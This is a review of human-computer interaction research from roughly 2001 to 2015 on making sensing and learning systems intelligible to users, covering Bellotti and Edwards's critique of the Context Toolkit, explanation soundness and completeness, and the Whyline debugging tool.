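# Intelligibility and explanatory debugging: human-computer interaction research on explaining sensing and learning systems, 2001–2015

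## Programs that sense and learn, and what their users need to understand

Research on intelligibility, a branch of human-computer interaction, studies how programs that react to sensors or learn from data can explain their behaviour to end users. End users are people who use a system without having built it and without training in programming or machine learning. Much of the early work dates from about 2001 to 2015, when these programs were moving into phones, offices and email. Researchers wanted to know how much end users must understand to predict such a system, correct it and trust it to the right degree, and how truthful and complete an explanation must be to make this possible.

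Suppose a woman is working alone in her office with a radio discussion playing. Her phone detects speech and locates itself in the office, so it infers that she is in a meeting and turns off its ringer. She then misses a call from her son's school. The screen shows the missed call but not why the phone did not ring, so she may well blame the network or herself. Even if she suspects the phone, she cannot find out which of its inferences was wrong, and she has no obvious way to prevent the same mistake.

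The incident is imaginary, but researchers had built all its parts. *SenSay* (Siewiorek, Smailagic and colleagues, 2003) described a phone connected to motion, light and sound sensors on its owner's body. When the sensors indicated a conversation, or the owner's calendar held an important event, the phone switched off its ringer and answered callers by text message. A caller with an emergency could get through by ringing again within three minutes. *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application* (Lim and Dey, 2011) presented Laksa, which used phone data to show a person's friends and colleagues whether that person was available. One of its rules marked the owner as unavailable when she was in her office and the phone detected talking. Lim and Dey's test scenarios included a missed contact, in which a friend saw the owner as unavailable although she was free, and the owner had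 to work out why.

### Context-aware applications and classifiers

SenSay and Laksa are context-aware applications, meaning that they sense their user's situation, such as place, sound or activity, and act on what they infer. Dey's *Understanding and Using Context* (2001) gave a broader definition that covers any program that uses context to provide information or services relevant to the user's task. Dey defined context as any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object that matters to the interaction. For an indoor tour guide, the presence of the visitor's companions is context because it may change which exhibits are worth showing, but the weather is not. Dey also described programs that combine readings from all the sensors in a conference room to infer that a meeting is under way, the kind of inference that failed in the woman's office.

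Such steps will sometimes fail. In *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, Antifakos, Kern and colleagues (2005) thought sensor-based applications were unlikely ever to be perfectly reliable, because sensor input is uncertain and often incomplete. Even a calendar gives only indirect evidence, since a meeting may have been cancelled. Khalil (2005) reasoned that an appointment from one to two o'clock makes it highly probable that the phone's owner is unavailable and has company.

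Erickson (2002), an interaction designer at IBM, drew a more sceptical conclusion. A phone might detect that it is motionless, in the dark and surrounded by loud sound, but this is very different from a person's awareness of being in a theatre. Erickson suggested that the phone pass such cues on and leave the judgement to people. A caller would be told that Lee has been motionless in a dim place with high ambient sound for 45 minutes, and would then decide whether to ring through. This prevents the phone from making a wrong inference, but the caller has to interpret the cues, and Lee may not want to share them. Most researchers who worked on explanations accepted that applications would keep making inferences and acting on them, and tried to make those inferences open to inspection.

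How hard that is depends on where the rule came from. WKAR (2006) broadcast a report on a Motorola engineer named Marturano, who had programmed his phone to stay silent on Sunday mornings so that it would not ring in church. On Sundays when he was elsewhere, he missed calls from his wife and son. He was annoyed but not puzzled, because he remembered setting the rule, and he could delete it. SenSay's owner would have had more difficulty, because programmers had written the rules, though a programmer could still have identified the one responsible.

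Laksa used a classifier, a learned program that assigns an input to one of several categories, to recognise sounds such as talking. Its developers supplied recorded samples rather than writing down what talking sounds like, and a training procedure identified which measurable properties, or features, went with talking, music and background noise. The result is a table of numbers that contains no stated reasons. Many of the features, including spectral entropy and a group of coefficients that summarise the shape of a sound's spectrum, also have no everyday name. Lim and Dey relabelled spectral entropy "pitch pureness" for their users and left the coefficients out of the display.

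Hand-written rules can also be hard to follow, though less so than learned programs. Erickson described a rental car that locked its doors whenever a door closed with the engine running, which locked out a driver who had got out to buy a newspaper. He had heard that newer cars waited for pressure on the accelerator or a weight in the driver's seat, but an active dog could supply either. Each patch makes the rules harder to follow. A learned program is hard to follow from the start, and if it keeps learning from its owner's data, its developers have never seen the version that fails.

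The systems of this period used four main kinds of model. Laksa used three of them: rules written by people to decide whether its owner was available, a decision tree to classify her motion, and naive Bayes to classify sound. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether the phone is tilted beyond a certain angle or the movement is stronger than a certain value. Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence and combines them. Suppose that talking and music are equally likely at first, and that the amount of silence in a clip is three times as common in talking as in music, while its range of pitches is half as common. The classifier multiplies the two ratios and gets odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of talking. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent of one another, which is seldom true of real sounds. The fourth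 kind, nearest neighbours, finds the stored cases most similar to a new one and bases its answer on what is known about them. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, used it to find listeners whose taste in music resembled a given person's, and then used decision trees to choose the songs. All four are simple compared with the large neural networks that came later, so it was at least practical to show end users the real reasoning, or most of it.

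Earlier programs called expert systems, which applied rules gathered from human experts, had offered explanations, mostly to specialists. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge reproduce a dialogue with one of them, the medical program MYCIN. A doctor could type "why" to see the purpose of a question and the rule behind it, or "how" to see which numbered rules supported a conclusion.

### Mental models and Norman's two gulfs

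A doctor reading MYCIN's rules already knew what a stain or a culture was, but the woman in the office starts with whatever picture of her phone she has formed by using it. Psychologists call a person's internal picture of how a system works a mental model. People use it to predict and explain the system's behaviour. In an essay in the 1983 collection *Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed that these models are incomplete and unstable, and that people forget details and confuse similar devices. He also called the models "unscientific", because people keep superstitious habits they know are unnecessary when those habits take little effort.

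Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, distinguished two kinds of mental model. A functional model is knowledge of how to use a thing, for instance that the phone goes quiet in meetings and that a key on its side turns the ringer back on. A structural model is knowledge of how and why the thing works, for instance that the phone combines a position with a sound category, and that a voice on the radio can count as talking. Usage varies, and Kieras and Bovair, in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, used the term only for structural models.

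Functional models are enough when a device works normally. According to UC Irvine's course notes *Mental models*, structural models are useful when something breaks down, but people find them difficult to acquire from use alone. The notes advise designers to help users form a good functional model quickly. That is sensible for a device whose faults a repairer will fix, but it doesn't help the phone's owner. However often she uses the phone, she sees only whether it rang, and either outcome fits many different mechanisms.

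Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, described two gulfs between a person's goals and the state of a machine, where users get stuck. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, set these gulfs within a theory of action. The gulf of evaluation is the effort of perceiving the machine's state, interpreting it and comparing it with what the person wanted. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the person wants and the physical actions that would bring it about.

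Norman's own refrigerator had two controls, one labelled for the freezer and one for fresh food. A user would expect each to govern its own compartment, but the two interacted. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. After any change the temperature took 24 hours to settle, and by then the user had forgotten the change. Norman thought that a clear statement of which control did what would have made the task much easier without any change to the machinery, and much of the later interest in explanations rests on this idea.

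*The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) describes how to bridge each gulf. Feedback helps with evaluation, and visible cues such as a drawer handle help with execution. A conceptual model, an idea of how the thing works, helps with both. In Norman's example, the handle of a filing cabinet showed plainly what to do while the drawer ran smoothly, but was no use once the drawer jammed. The landlady who owned the cabinet blamed herself for being bad with mechanical things. Norman guessed that the mechanism was out of alignment, and twisted and banged until the drawer opened.

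For the phone's owner, the gulf of evaluation lies between missing a call and discovering that the phone mistook a radio for a conversation. The gulf of execution lies between that discovery and making a change that would help, such as adding a rule that silences the phone only when the calendar also shows an appointment, or teaching the classifier that this sound is a radio. A learned system widens both gulfs because she can't see its inferences and its numbers don't correspond to anything she would think of adjusting. Lim and Dey met the second difficulty when they designed Laksa. They let users try out changed conditions for overall availability but not for sound, since nobody could meaningfully alter the entropy of a noise.

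### Why correction counts as debugging

Debugging is a programmer's word for finding and removing faults in code, so applying it to what the phone's owner wants to do needs some justification. Kulesza and colleagues argued that only the end user can repair a learned system when it goes wrong. The system's behaviour is fully specified only once it has learned from a particular person's data, and by then the developers are not there and could not say what that person wanted in any case. Kulesza and colleagues used "end-user debugging" to mean deliberately adjusting a system's reasoning, after its first training, to bring it closer to what the user expects. Dey had made a related point in 2001, that designers will not think of everything individual users need and that the end user is best placed to adapt an application further.

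The word "deliberately" is important to the definition. Turning her ringer back on would undo one mistake but leave its cause in place. If the woman instead finds the cause, changes it and checks that the phone now rings through a radio programme, she has gone through the same steps as a programmer with a faulty function. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because a programmer can usually read the code and often has a written specification to test it against. The end user has neither, and judges the system against her own expectations, which may shift as she sees what it can do. A learned program may also have no defect in the ordinary sense, since the training procedure did exactly what its authors intended with the examples it had. Treating correction as debugging is still useful, because people who debug need to know how a thing works, which makes the structural mental model a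 practical requirement.

### Soundness and completeness

An explanation is the obvious way to supply that model, but it can be untrue or leave things out. Kulesza and colleagues describe these two dimensions with terms from formal logic, soundness and completeness. In logic, a deductive system is sound if every statement it can produce is true, and complete if it can produce every true statement. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part of it is true of the underlying system, and complete to the extent that it describes all of that system. Kulesza and colleagues summarize soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth." Unlike in logic, both properties come in degrees for explanations, so a designer can vary one without changing the other, as the researchers did when they tested the two on a music recommender.

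Suppose the phone adds up weighted evidence from three sources: place, sound and calendar. When the total passes a threshold, the ringer turns off. The message "Detected talking added to the evidence for a meeting" is sound because it accurately describes what happened, but it is far from complete because it leaves out the other two sources and the threshold. A fuller message covers every source and outcome: "The ringer turns off if you are in the office, talking is detected and your calendar shows an appointment; otherwise it stays on." This message is complete but unsound, because the phone has no such rule, and strong evidence from two sources can silence it even when the calendar is empty. A user who believed the message would clear her calendar to keep the ringer on and still miss calls.

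Designers give up some soundness and completeness for good reasons. Replacing weighted evidence with a tidy rule makes an explanation easier to read but less sound. Lim and Dey's decision to hide the spectral coefficients made their explanation less complete. For many classifiers, a perfectly sound and complete explanation would have to show the whole model, and Kulesza and colleagues pointed out that taking in information uses up a user's limited attention.

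Both terms measure how well an explanation describes the system, whether or not the system is right about the world. "The ringer went off because talking was detected in your office" can be a sound explanation of the missed call even though the woman was alone with a radio. It is useful to her because it shows that the phone was wrong, and where. Such an explanation may lower her trust in the phone, as it should if the phone regularly mistakes radios for meetings.

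## Bellotti and Edwards's case for intelligible context-aware systems

The phone could explain the missed call only if the program that controls its ringer had a record of why the ringer went silent. Whether it has one depends on how engineers divide the work between programs. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards, researchers at Xerox PARC, argued that a popular division would leave users without explanations, and they proposed principles for making context-aware systems intelligible. Their essay replied to the lead article of a special issue on context-aware computing, Dey, Abowd and Salber's *A Conceptual Framework and a Toolkit for Supporting the Rapid Prototyping of Context-Aware Applications*, which separated applications from the software that senses and infers.

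### The Context Toolkit

Programmers of early context-aware applications often wrote the code for a particular sensor directly into the application. Changing the sensor then meant rewriting the application, and other programs could not share the readings. Dey and colleagues built the Context Toolkit to supply ready-made parts for sensing. They took the idea from graphical interfaces, where a programmer can use an existing menu without knowing whether people will point at it with a mouse or a pen.

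A context widget takes readings from a sensor and reports significant changes, such as someone moving to another room. An interpreter turns these reports into more abstract information, for instance by converting coordinates to a street name. An aggregator gathers the reports about one person, place or object. A service carries out an action, such as turning on a light, and a discoverer keeps a register of the running components. All of these components run separately from the applications, so many applications can share them.

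Dey and colleagues showed how to rebuild a call-forwarding system from these parts for an office where people wear infrared badges. When a sensor detects a badge, its widget uses an interpreter to convert the badge number into a name, then passes the location to that person's aggregator. The application gets the location from the aggregator, uses another interpreter to find the nearest telephone extension, and shows it to the receptionist. If the office replaced the badges with floor sensors, nobody would have to rewrite the application.

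The same arrangement can pass a guess to an application as though it were a fact. In one of Dey and colleagues' examples, a Meeting widget takes input from a Presence widget and assumes that a meeting is beginning when two or more people are in a room. An application that relies on the Meeting widget receives a report that a meeting is beginning, but not the head count or the assumption. If two colleagues are eating lunch in the room and the application silences their phones, the only reason it can display is "meeting". Bellotti and Edwards described such applications as "ignorant of their own inferences" and concluded that they could not usefully explain their actions to users.

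Dey and colleagues had partly foreseen the difficulty. Widgets hid sensor details by default, but an application could request the sensor's type, resolution and accuracy, and how it acquired its data. Separation therefore doesn't make explanation impossible. But these details describe the sensor more than the reasoning, and knowing a presence detector's accuracy would not reveal the two-person rule. Programmers also have to think to request these details, even though a toolkit is attractive because it spares them from having to think about them.

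Bellotti and Edwards rightly complained that the framework did not guarantee users enough information to understand and respond to their situation. They wanted application designers to modify the shared parts to add what was missing, even though this gives up some of the convenience of reuse. For example, if people's devices start exchanging notes automatically at a conference, the participants might want to know whether infrared or radio triggered the exchange, since infrared needs a line of sight and radio needs only proximity. An application can't show them this unless someone has arranged for the widgets and interpreters to pass the information on.

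### The thermostat

The essay's main illustration is a home air conditioner. It can measure the temperature, but it can't determine when a room is too hot, because that depends on the people in it. A woman who has just come back from a jog may find her regular setting too warm, and two people who share a house may keep changing each other's settings. Manufacturers therefore provide a thermostat that people can adjust.

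The thermostat also shows roughly what temperature the machine is set to maintain. An owner who knows only this can deduce that something is wrong with the machine if the room is very hot but the setting looks reasonable. Bellotti and Edwards then imagined that the thermostat was in an unknown location, had no display, or existed without the owner's knowledge. The air conditioner might work perfectly well from an engineer's point of view, but the owner would struggle to make it work for her. They thought that an application built with the toolkit risked putting its users in roughly this position.

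The air conditioner is a good example of why machines should show people their state, but it is an easy case. It compares one measured quantity with one chosen number, and most people already have an adequate structural model of that. A phone that combines location, sound and calendar data has no single number it could display to let its owner diagnose a mistake. The thermostat also doesn't have to infer whether people are comfortable, because its designers left that judgement to the people in the room.

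### What sensors cannot settle

Bellotti and Edwards thought that designers should leave many other judgements to people. They accepted that machines can respond on their own to a well-defined physical environment, as an aircraft's autopilot does, though even this takes great effort. Boeing needed 10,000 people and four years to complete the 777. Offices and homes are harder, because people act on intentions, moods and dislikes that no sensor detects. The essay draws on Lucy Suchman's 1987 work on how people improvise. If people decide what to do by responding to circumstances, a designer can't list the right responses in advance. A system also can't rely on people to report their own state, because they forget to update even simple details such as whether they are available.

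Relations between people are even harder for a system to detect. It can detect that a manager and her assistant are in the same room, but not whether she trusts him or what she trusts him with. Bellotti and Edwards reported previously unpublished research in which many people were uncomfortable sharing the notes they took, although designers had often proposed sharing notes automatically at meetings.

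This premise combines a claim about what systems can detect with a claim about what people want. Bellotti and Edwards wrote that a system cannot distinguish a speech from an inappropriately emotional outburst, a limit that better recognition software might overcome. But better recognition would not show what someone wants the system to do. A phone could identify a conversation perfectly and still be wrong to silence the ringer, because its owner is waiting to hear from her son's school. The argument is strongest on this second claim, though "cannot" is still an overstatement, since people's wishes are often regular enough to guess.

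Other researchers questioned the framework's idea of context more deeply. Chalmers observed that definitions like that of Dey and colleagues favour features that are easy to track and record over subjective experience, including what people remember of similar situations. Dourish argued that treating context as something for a computer to represent misunderstands its role in everyday activity. Bellotti and Edwards, by contrast, wanted systems to represent a great deal about a situation but leave most of the interpreting to people.

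### Intelligibility and accountability

Bellotti and Edwards defined intelligibility as a requirement on systems that act on what they infer about context. Such systems must be able to show their users "what they know, how they know it, and what they are doing about ...". The phone in the opening example would have to show that it had inferred a meeting from the office location and the sound of talking, and that it had turned off the ringer. Its missed-call screen showed none of this. The definition does not specify how truthful or complete the account must be, so a message that mentioned the talking but not the location would arguably satisfy it.

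The essay defines accountability as users being answerable to one another for actions that affect others, which a system must ensure when it mediates those actions using inferences about a social situation. For example, a system that shares meeting notes should let their owner find out who has read or copied them. The essay also uses the word more loosely for systems, calling them accountable when users can understand how they interpret the world. For this looser sense, Bellotti and Edwards cited Paul Dourish's 1997 work on systems that give accounts of their own behaviour.

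Bellotti and Edwards took their concern with other people from a privacy framework that Bellotti and Abigail Sellen published in 1993. Bellotti and Sellen had noticed that computers let people act unseen by those affected, sometimes without leaving any sign of who acted. In their framework, they asked what information a system captures about someone, what it does with it, who can access it, and for what purpose. Bellotti and Edwards extended the framework from privacy to everything a system does on a user's behalf.

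Two incidents show why they thought this necessary. At Apple, a system played sounds whenever someone opened the public folders on a colleague's hard drive. People had shared these folders voluntarily, but some were disturbed to hear how often strangers looked through them. At EuroPARC, Xerox's laboratory in Europe, a system called PEPYS recorded people's movements and inferred their activities, often wrongly. People were upset that it gave them no feedback at the time. Bellotti learned that PEPYS had tracked her even before she volunteered to use it.

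The essay's four design principles follow from these concerns:

- Inform users of what the system can currently do and how it understands the situation. Someone whose device comes within range of a system should learn that she has, in effect, arrived somewhere.
- Provide feedback, both before an action ("What will happen if I do this?") and during and after it.
- Enforce the disclosure of identity and actions, particularly when people share restricted information.
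- Give users control over actions that affect them, whether a system or another person takes them, especially where interests conflict.

Bellotti and Edwards did not regard these as hard rules. A designer could reject one, for example because it made the system too slow, but had to do so deliberately.

### Three degrees of doubt

Bellotti and Edwards argued that users' control over an application depends on how easily they get the outcome they want, not on how often they take part. The right amount of involvement therefore varies with the doubt about that outcome. This answers the objection that giving users control defeats the purpose of an application, because people will spend their time answering its questions if it has to ask before doing anything.

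When the system has only slight doubt about what the user wants, it should act and offer an effective way to correct the action. When the doubt is significant, it should propose an action and wait for confirmation. When it has no real basis for inferring what the user wants, it should offer a choice of actions. A phone might silence itself during an appointment marked as a meeting, ask first if it detects talking but finds nothing in the calendar, and display the ringer options in a place it has no data about.

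Bellotti and Edwards gave the AutoCorrect feature in Microsoft Word as an example of poor design. It usually made the right change, but people found it infuriating because its mistakes were hard to undo or prevent. It also had no way to prompt the user when a change was more doubtful.

The scheme depends on an estimate of uncertainty about what the user wants, but the essay gives no method for producing one. A high score from a sound classifier is not enough. The scheme also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Wrongly silencing a phone may matter far more to a parent expecting an urgent call than to someone expecting none, even if the uncertainty is the same. Asking for confirmation also interrupts the user, which is awkward for a phone meant to prevent interruptions.

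Dey and colleagues had been working on a similar remedy. They admitted that their applications falsely assumed perfectly accurate sensing. In one approach they explored, the system showed users the possible interpretations of ambiguous sensor data and let them choose, with a default for users who did not respond. The two groups were closer on this point than the essay suggests, though Dey and colleagues were resolving doubt about what had happened, while Bellotti and Edwards were also concerned with what should happen next.

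### Explaining inferences or making fewer of them

Bellotti and Edwards reached a conclusion more radical than their principles. They thought complex systems for automatic interpretation were inappropriate, because the same inputs can support several plausible readings of a situation. They considered systems that combined simple data with very clever inference "destined to fail". Like Erickson, they preferred to give people rich information and let them interpret it. A phone designed this way makes no inferences about meetings that it would have to explain.

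Yet the definition of intelligibility applies to systems that do infer and act, and Bellotti and Edwards allowed that inference is sometimes useful within a particular application. The two recommendations, to make fewer inferences and to explain them, suit different conditions. If a phone's guesses about its owner's wishes are mostly wrong, explanations will only document its failures, and the designer would do better to remove the guessing. If the guesses are usually right, the owner benefits from letting the phone act, and explanations can help her with the exceptions. The thermostat and the argument about improvisation support making fewer inferences. The case for explaining inferences also assumes that people can understand the explanations and do something useful with them.

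Bellotti and Edwards ran no experiment to test that assumption. They argued from familiar devices, reported incidents and their own experience. Their examples show that hidden inferences can mislead and upset people, but not that an explanation would have helped.

### Replies from users and toolkit builders

Louise Barkhuus and Dey studied control in 2003, using mobile phone applications that differed in how much the phone did by itself. With personalisation, the owner changes the settings. With passive context-awareness, the phone detects a change, such as a new time zone, and alerts its owner, who decides whether to reset the clock. With active context-awareness, the phone resets the clock automatically. Participants felt less in control with both context-aware versions than with personalisation, but preferred them anyway. Barkhuus and Dey concluded that users will accept a large degree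 of autonomy if an application is useful enough to outweigh their limited control (quoted in Nova, 2007, *User experience of automation on context-aware applications*). They also warned that people who liked the active services at first might become frustrated and turn them off.

Barkhuus and Dey's result weakens any claim that people will reject systems that act for them. It also raises a problem for deferring to users as a remedy, because participants felt a loss of control even when the phone left the decision to them. That feeling may depend on the application, since a feasibility study described in *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users* found that people were willing to let a phone configure itself and felt no loss of control. But Barkhuus and Dey varied how much the phone did on its own, not how well its actions were explained, so their result doesn't show whether intelligibility helps.

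The two sides soon wrote a paper together about the architecture. In *Stuck in the Middle*, Edwards, Bellotti, Dey and colleagues (2003) agreed that software hidden from users still shapes their experience, because it makes some kinds of application easy to build and others hard. They added that researchers can judge this effect only indirectly, by building and testing applications. They learned little from an email program they had built to try out a new way of organising documents, because its poor usability overshadowed the feature they wanted to evaluate.

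Dey later tried to answer the 2001 objection while keeping shared components. In *Support for context-aware intelligibility and control*, Dey and Newberger (2009) acknowledged that existing toolkits had no general way to expose an application's logic to interface designers. They added a component called a Situation to the Context Toolkit. A programmer states a rule, such as turning on a light when someone enters a room, and the Situation finds the relevant widgets, monitors their reports and triggers the action. It also lets an interface display or change the rule's current values, and reports when an input changes or an action takes place. A designer can then show users why the light came on without taking apart the sensing software. Lim and Dey later extended the toolkit to generate explanations automatically.

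Situations resolve much of the engineering objection because they let an application use shared components and still access the reasons for its behavior. Dey and Newberger evaluated them with programmers and interface designers, and used them to augment three common applications. These evaluations address whether developers can build intelligible interfaces, but not whether end users understand them.

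Exposing a system's internal workings can also cause problems. Edwards, Newman and Poole (2010), in *The Infrastructure Problem in HCI*, described how technical concepts carry over into interfaces that ordinary people have to use. Many systems control access to files with a list of users and their permissions. Computers can process this list efficiently, and interfaces typically show it to users almost unchanged, but people decide what to share based on the occasion, the content and the state of a relationship. An accurate display of the list can therefore fail to help someone decide whom to trust with a document.

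Later work kept only part of Bellotti and Edwards's programme. Dey and Newberger, and later Vermeulen in a dissertation on ubiquitous computing, paired intelligibility with control but left out accountability between users. An interface built on that pairing could tell a user why the system shared her notes and let her stop it from doing so again, without telling her who had read them.

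## The Whyline and other interfaces that answer why and why-not questions

Bellotti and Edwards had no experimental evidence that an explanation would help anyone. Some evidence came soon afterwards from research on tools for programmers, who face a problem like the phone owner's when a program misbehaves. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2004) described a debugging tool that offers a menu of questions about what a program has just done, such as "why didn't this button do anything?" When the programmer picks one, the tool shows the events that led to that outcome. Ko, Myers and two colleagues later built the same idea into a word processor, and a separate team built it into a room full of sensors. Both systems were for people who hadn't written the software.

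### Debugging by guesswork

The usual debugging tools have changed little in decades. A breakpoint pauses the program at a chosen line, stepping runs it one line at a time, and a print statement displays a chosen value. With each of these, the programmer has to decide where to look, which amounts to guessing the cause before seeing any evidence. If the guess is wrong, the information they get is accurate but irrelevant to the bug. Ko and Myers (2008) reported in *Debugging Reinvented* that, in their studies, developers' first guesses were wrong almost 90% of the time.

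Wrong guesses also create new faults. Ko and Myers had watched people program in Alice, a teaching language for building animated 3D worlds, and traced half of all errors to false assumptions that programmers made while trying to fix an earlier error.

When a program failed, though, these programmers asked about things they could see. They asked why something had happened or, in 68% of cases, why something had not. They asked only about things the program might plausibly have done, so a menu could list the likely questions even though infinitely many things fail to happen in any run. The answer to a why-not question might be that the event did happen but had no visible effect, that nothing in the program could cause it, or that a particular chain of events had led to a different result.

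### Pac-Man in Alice

One participant, whom Ko and Myers called Ellen, was using Alice to make a Pac-Man game in which Pac shrinks when a ghost catches him. The ghost touched Pac, but he stayed the same size. Ellen pressed a "why" button, opened the "why didn't" menu for Pac and chose the question about resizing. A small timeline appeared, with arrows showing that a test had come out false because Pac had already eaten the big dot. Her code was correctly following a rule she had written, and without the answer she might have looked for an error that did not exist.

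To answer the programmer's questions, Alice kept a history of each object's property values. The question menu listed the visible changes that the code could make, and moving the mouse over a question highlighted the code responsible. An answer to a "why did" question showed at most two of the conditions behind an event, because a full history would have crowded the display. The programmer could click to go further back.

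Ko and Myers gave nine master's students in human-computer interaction 90 minutes each to build a Pac-Man game with six required behaviours. Their programming experience ranged from beginner's Visual Basic to extensive C++ and Java. Four had taken part in an earlier study without the Whyline and completed 2.25 behaviours on average, while the five who had it completed 3.20. In six cases, someone in each group made the same mistake and saw the same failure. Finding the cause took 49 to 330 seconds without the Whyline and 8 to 38 seconds with it, an average improvement by a factor of 7.8. In the slowest case, both participants had told Pac to shrink to size zero, which Alice ignores. The one without the Whyline moved code and the camera around for five and a half minutes before suspecting the resize command.

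The factor of nearly eight is encouraging but imprecise. It comes from a few people in two separate studies, and from only the six episodes that happened to match. The researchers also redesigned the tool between sessions. The first participant used a version without "why didn't" questions and called it useless, while the last found the tool useful for all five of their questions.

In two of the six matched cases, participants spotted their mistake while browsing the menu, before reading any answer. One saw that the menu offered questions about only one of two dots and realised that she had confused them. Ko and Myers thought the menu was the most helpful part of the tool. It kept people from asking about things the program could not do, and so corrected their understanding of the program.

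### Tracing a Java program

Programs in Java, a general-purpose language for professional software, execute far more operations than an Alice world. One Java program that Ko and Myers tested normally ran for less than a second and produced 16.5 million recorded events. They rebuilt the Whyline around such a recording, called an execution trace. As a program loads, the tool adds instructions that record each assignment of a value, each call from one piece of code to another and each mouse click. The tool also saves code that the program referred to but never ran, because the reason something did not happen may be in that code.

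After the program stops, the Whyline redraws its output from the trace. The programmer moves a slider to the moment of failure and clicks on whatever looks wrong. To build the menu of questions, the tool starts from the instruction that drew the clicked item and searches the code for everything that could have affected it. Much of this code belongs to libraries that the programmer has never seen, so the menu keeps only code that she wrote or refers to directly. The wording of the questions comes from names in the code, so the questions are hard to understand when the names are cryptic. Ko and Myers chose nine bug reports at random and found a suitable question for eight. The ninth was a request for a feature that the program did not have.

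A text field whose background colour depends on its state can show how the tool finds its answers. This is a simplified version of one of their examples:

```
1  if the text is invalid
2      if the field is enabled
3          set the background to red
4      otherwise
5          set the background to grey
6  if the override is on
7      set the background to black
8  draw the field in the background colour
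```

Suppose a programmer types something invalid, expects the field to turn red and sees grey. She clicks on the field and asks why its colour is grey. The Whyline starts at line 8 and works backwards along two kinds of link. A data dependence connects a step to the earlier step that produced a value it used. Line 8 used a colour that line 5 was the last to set. A control dependence connects a step to the condition that allowed it to run. Line 5 ran because line 2 found the field disabled, and line 2 ran because line 1 found the text invalid. The answer leaves out line 7 because it never ran. The programmer can then ask why the field was disabled, which leads to the line that last changed that setting. Computer scientists call this procedure dynamic slicing because it isolates the part of a program that affected one result in one run.

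If she asks instead why the colour is not red, the trace contains no event to start from. The tool searches the code for lines that could have supplied red and finds line 3. It compares the route red would have taken to line 8 with the route grey took, and finds that they diverge at the source. It then checks whether line 3 ran. It did not, because the field was disabled and execution took the other branch at line 2. If line 2 had not run either, the search would have moved back to line 1, and then to whatever should have triggered this code.

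The Whyline gives a different kind of answer if the field is enabled and the override is on. In that case line 3 runs, but line 7 replaces red with black before anything appears on the screen. The Whyline then reports that the program set the colour to red and later overwrote it. This helps a programmer who has assumed that line 3 is broken.

These answers are sound with respect to the recording, since every event in them took place. "Why didn't" answers are harder to make complete. If the program never loaded the code that should have made a call, that call cannot appear in the answer. Ko and Myers presented these answers as sets of potential explanations and pointed out that only the developer can choose among the possible fixes. In the example, the programmer could get red by enabling the field or by rewriting line 2, and the trace does not record which she intended.

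When Ko and Myers tested the performance of recording on five Java programs, the programs ran between 1.7 and 15 times slower than normal, and the largest trace took up 284 megabytes. Ko and Myers considered the method impractical for runs of more than a few minutes.

### Two tests of the Java version

For a pilot study, Ko and Myers used a 500-line painting program in which the colour sliders produced the wrong colours because one line read the green slider instead of the blue one. Nine people looked for the cause with the Whyline. Their backgrounds included psychology and food science, and one had never seen a line of code. They took a median of 4 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for 18 self-described Java experts who had used ordinary tools in an earlier study.

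Among the Whyline users, novices tended to do better than experienced programmers. Novices asked why the line was blue. The experienced programmers thought of the same question, but then formed theories about the sliders and searched the menu for a question to test those theories. One said they had not expected the tool to connect the slider with the colour. An explanation that starts from visible output helps most when people are willing to start there, and expertise can make them less willing.

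The pilot compared people from different studies on a single small bug. Ko and Myers followed it with a controlled experiment, reported in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (2009). They recruited 20 master's students in software engineering with a median of a year and a half of industry experience. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used the same interface with breakpoints and stepping instead of the questions. Both groups investigated two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a 150,000-line diagramming program that none of them knew. Participants had 30 minutes per report to find the cause and recommend a change.

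The first report was a request to remove a checkbox that did nothing. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three in the other group, and the Whyline users took half as long. Most people would start by searching the code for the words next to the checkbox, but ArgoUML kept those words in a separate compressed file. Whyline users could click on the checkbox and ask where it came from. The second report was about a list of classes that left out any class that shared its name with another. Four Whyline users found the cause, and nobody in the other group did. The groups did not differ in speed, because most participants ran out of time.

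The median number of "why didn't" questions was zero for both bugs, even though a name missing from a list seems a natural subject for one. Participants usually clicked on the name that did appear, asked why it was there and worked from there towards the underlying list. In the Alice study, by contrast, 19 of the 24 questions were "why didn't" questions. Some of the Java answers took up to a minute to compute, which frustrated people, but Ko and Myers could not tell whether participants avoided "why didn't" questions, overlooked them or did not need them. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for "why did" answers but hardly any for "why didn't" answers.

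It also showed a limit of causal traces. Whyline users often reached the faulty code for the second bug and then spent a long time working out what was wrong with it. The tool could show what the program had done but had no information about what the program was supposed to do. The researchers were also cautious about their results because the sample was small and neither group could edit the program, which ruled out the common debugging strategy of changing code to see what happens.

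### Language models and missing traces

Researchers have since used language models to avoid the Whyline's fixed menu and resource-intensive recordings. *Sketch Bug* (2026), which presents a debugging tool based on sketching, criticises the Whyline for limiting programmers to questions prepared in advance. In *ChatDBG* (2024), Levin, van Kempen and colleagues had already presented a debugger that accepts any typed question. To answer, a language model runs debugger commands on the stopped program and reads its variables and source code. Because it has no recording, it must infer earlier events from the program's state when it stopped.

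GPT-4 gave an accurate explanation and a usable fix in 57% of trials on 22 faulty student programs when asked only "why?" A more specific question raised the figure to 67%, and one follow-up request raised it to 85%. Levin and colleagues graded the responses themselves and did not test the tool with programmers. Newer models would probably score higher, but their answers would still be inferences unless the debugger also gave them a record of the program's run.

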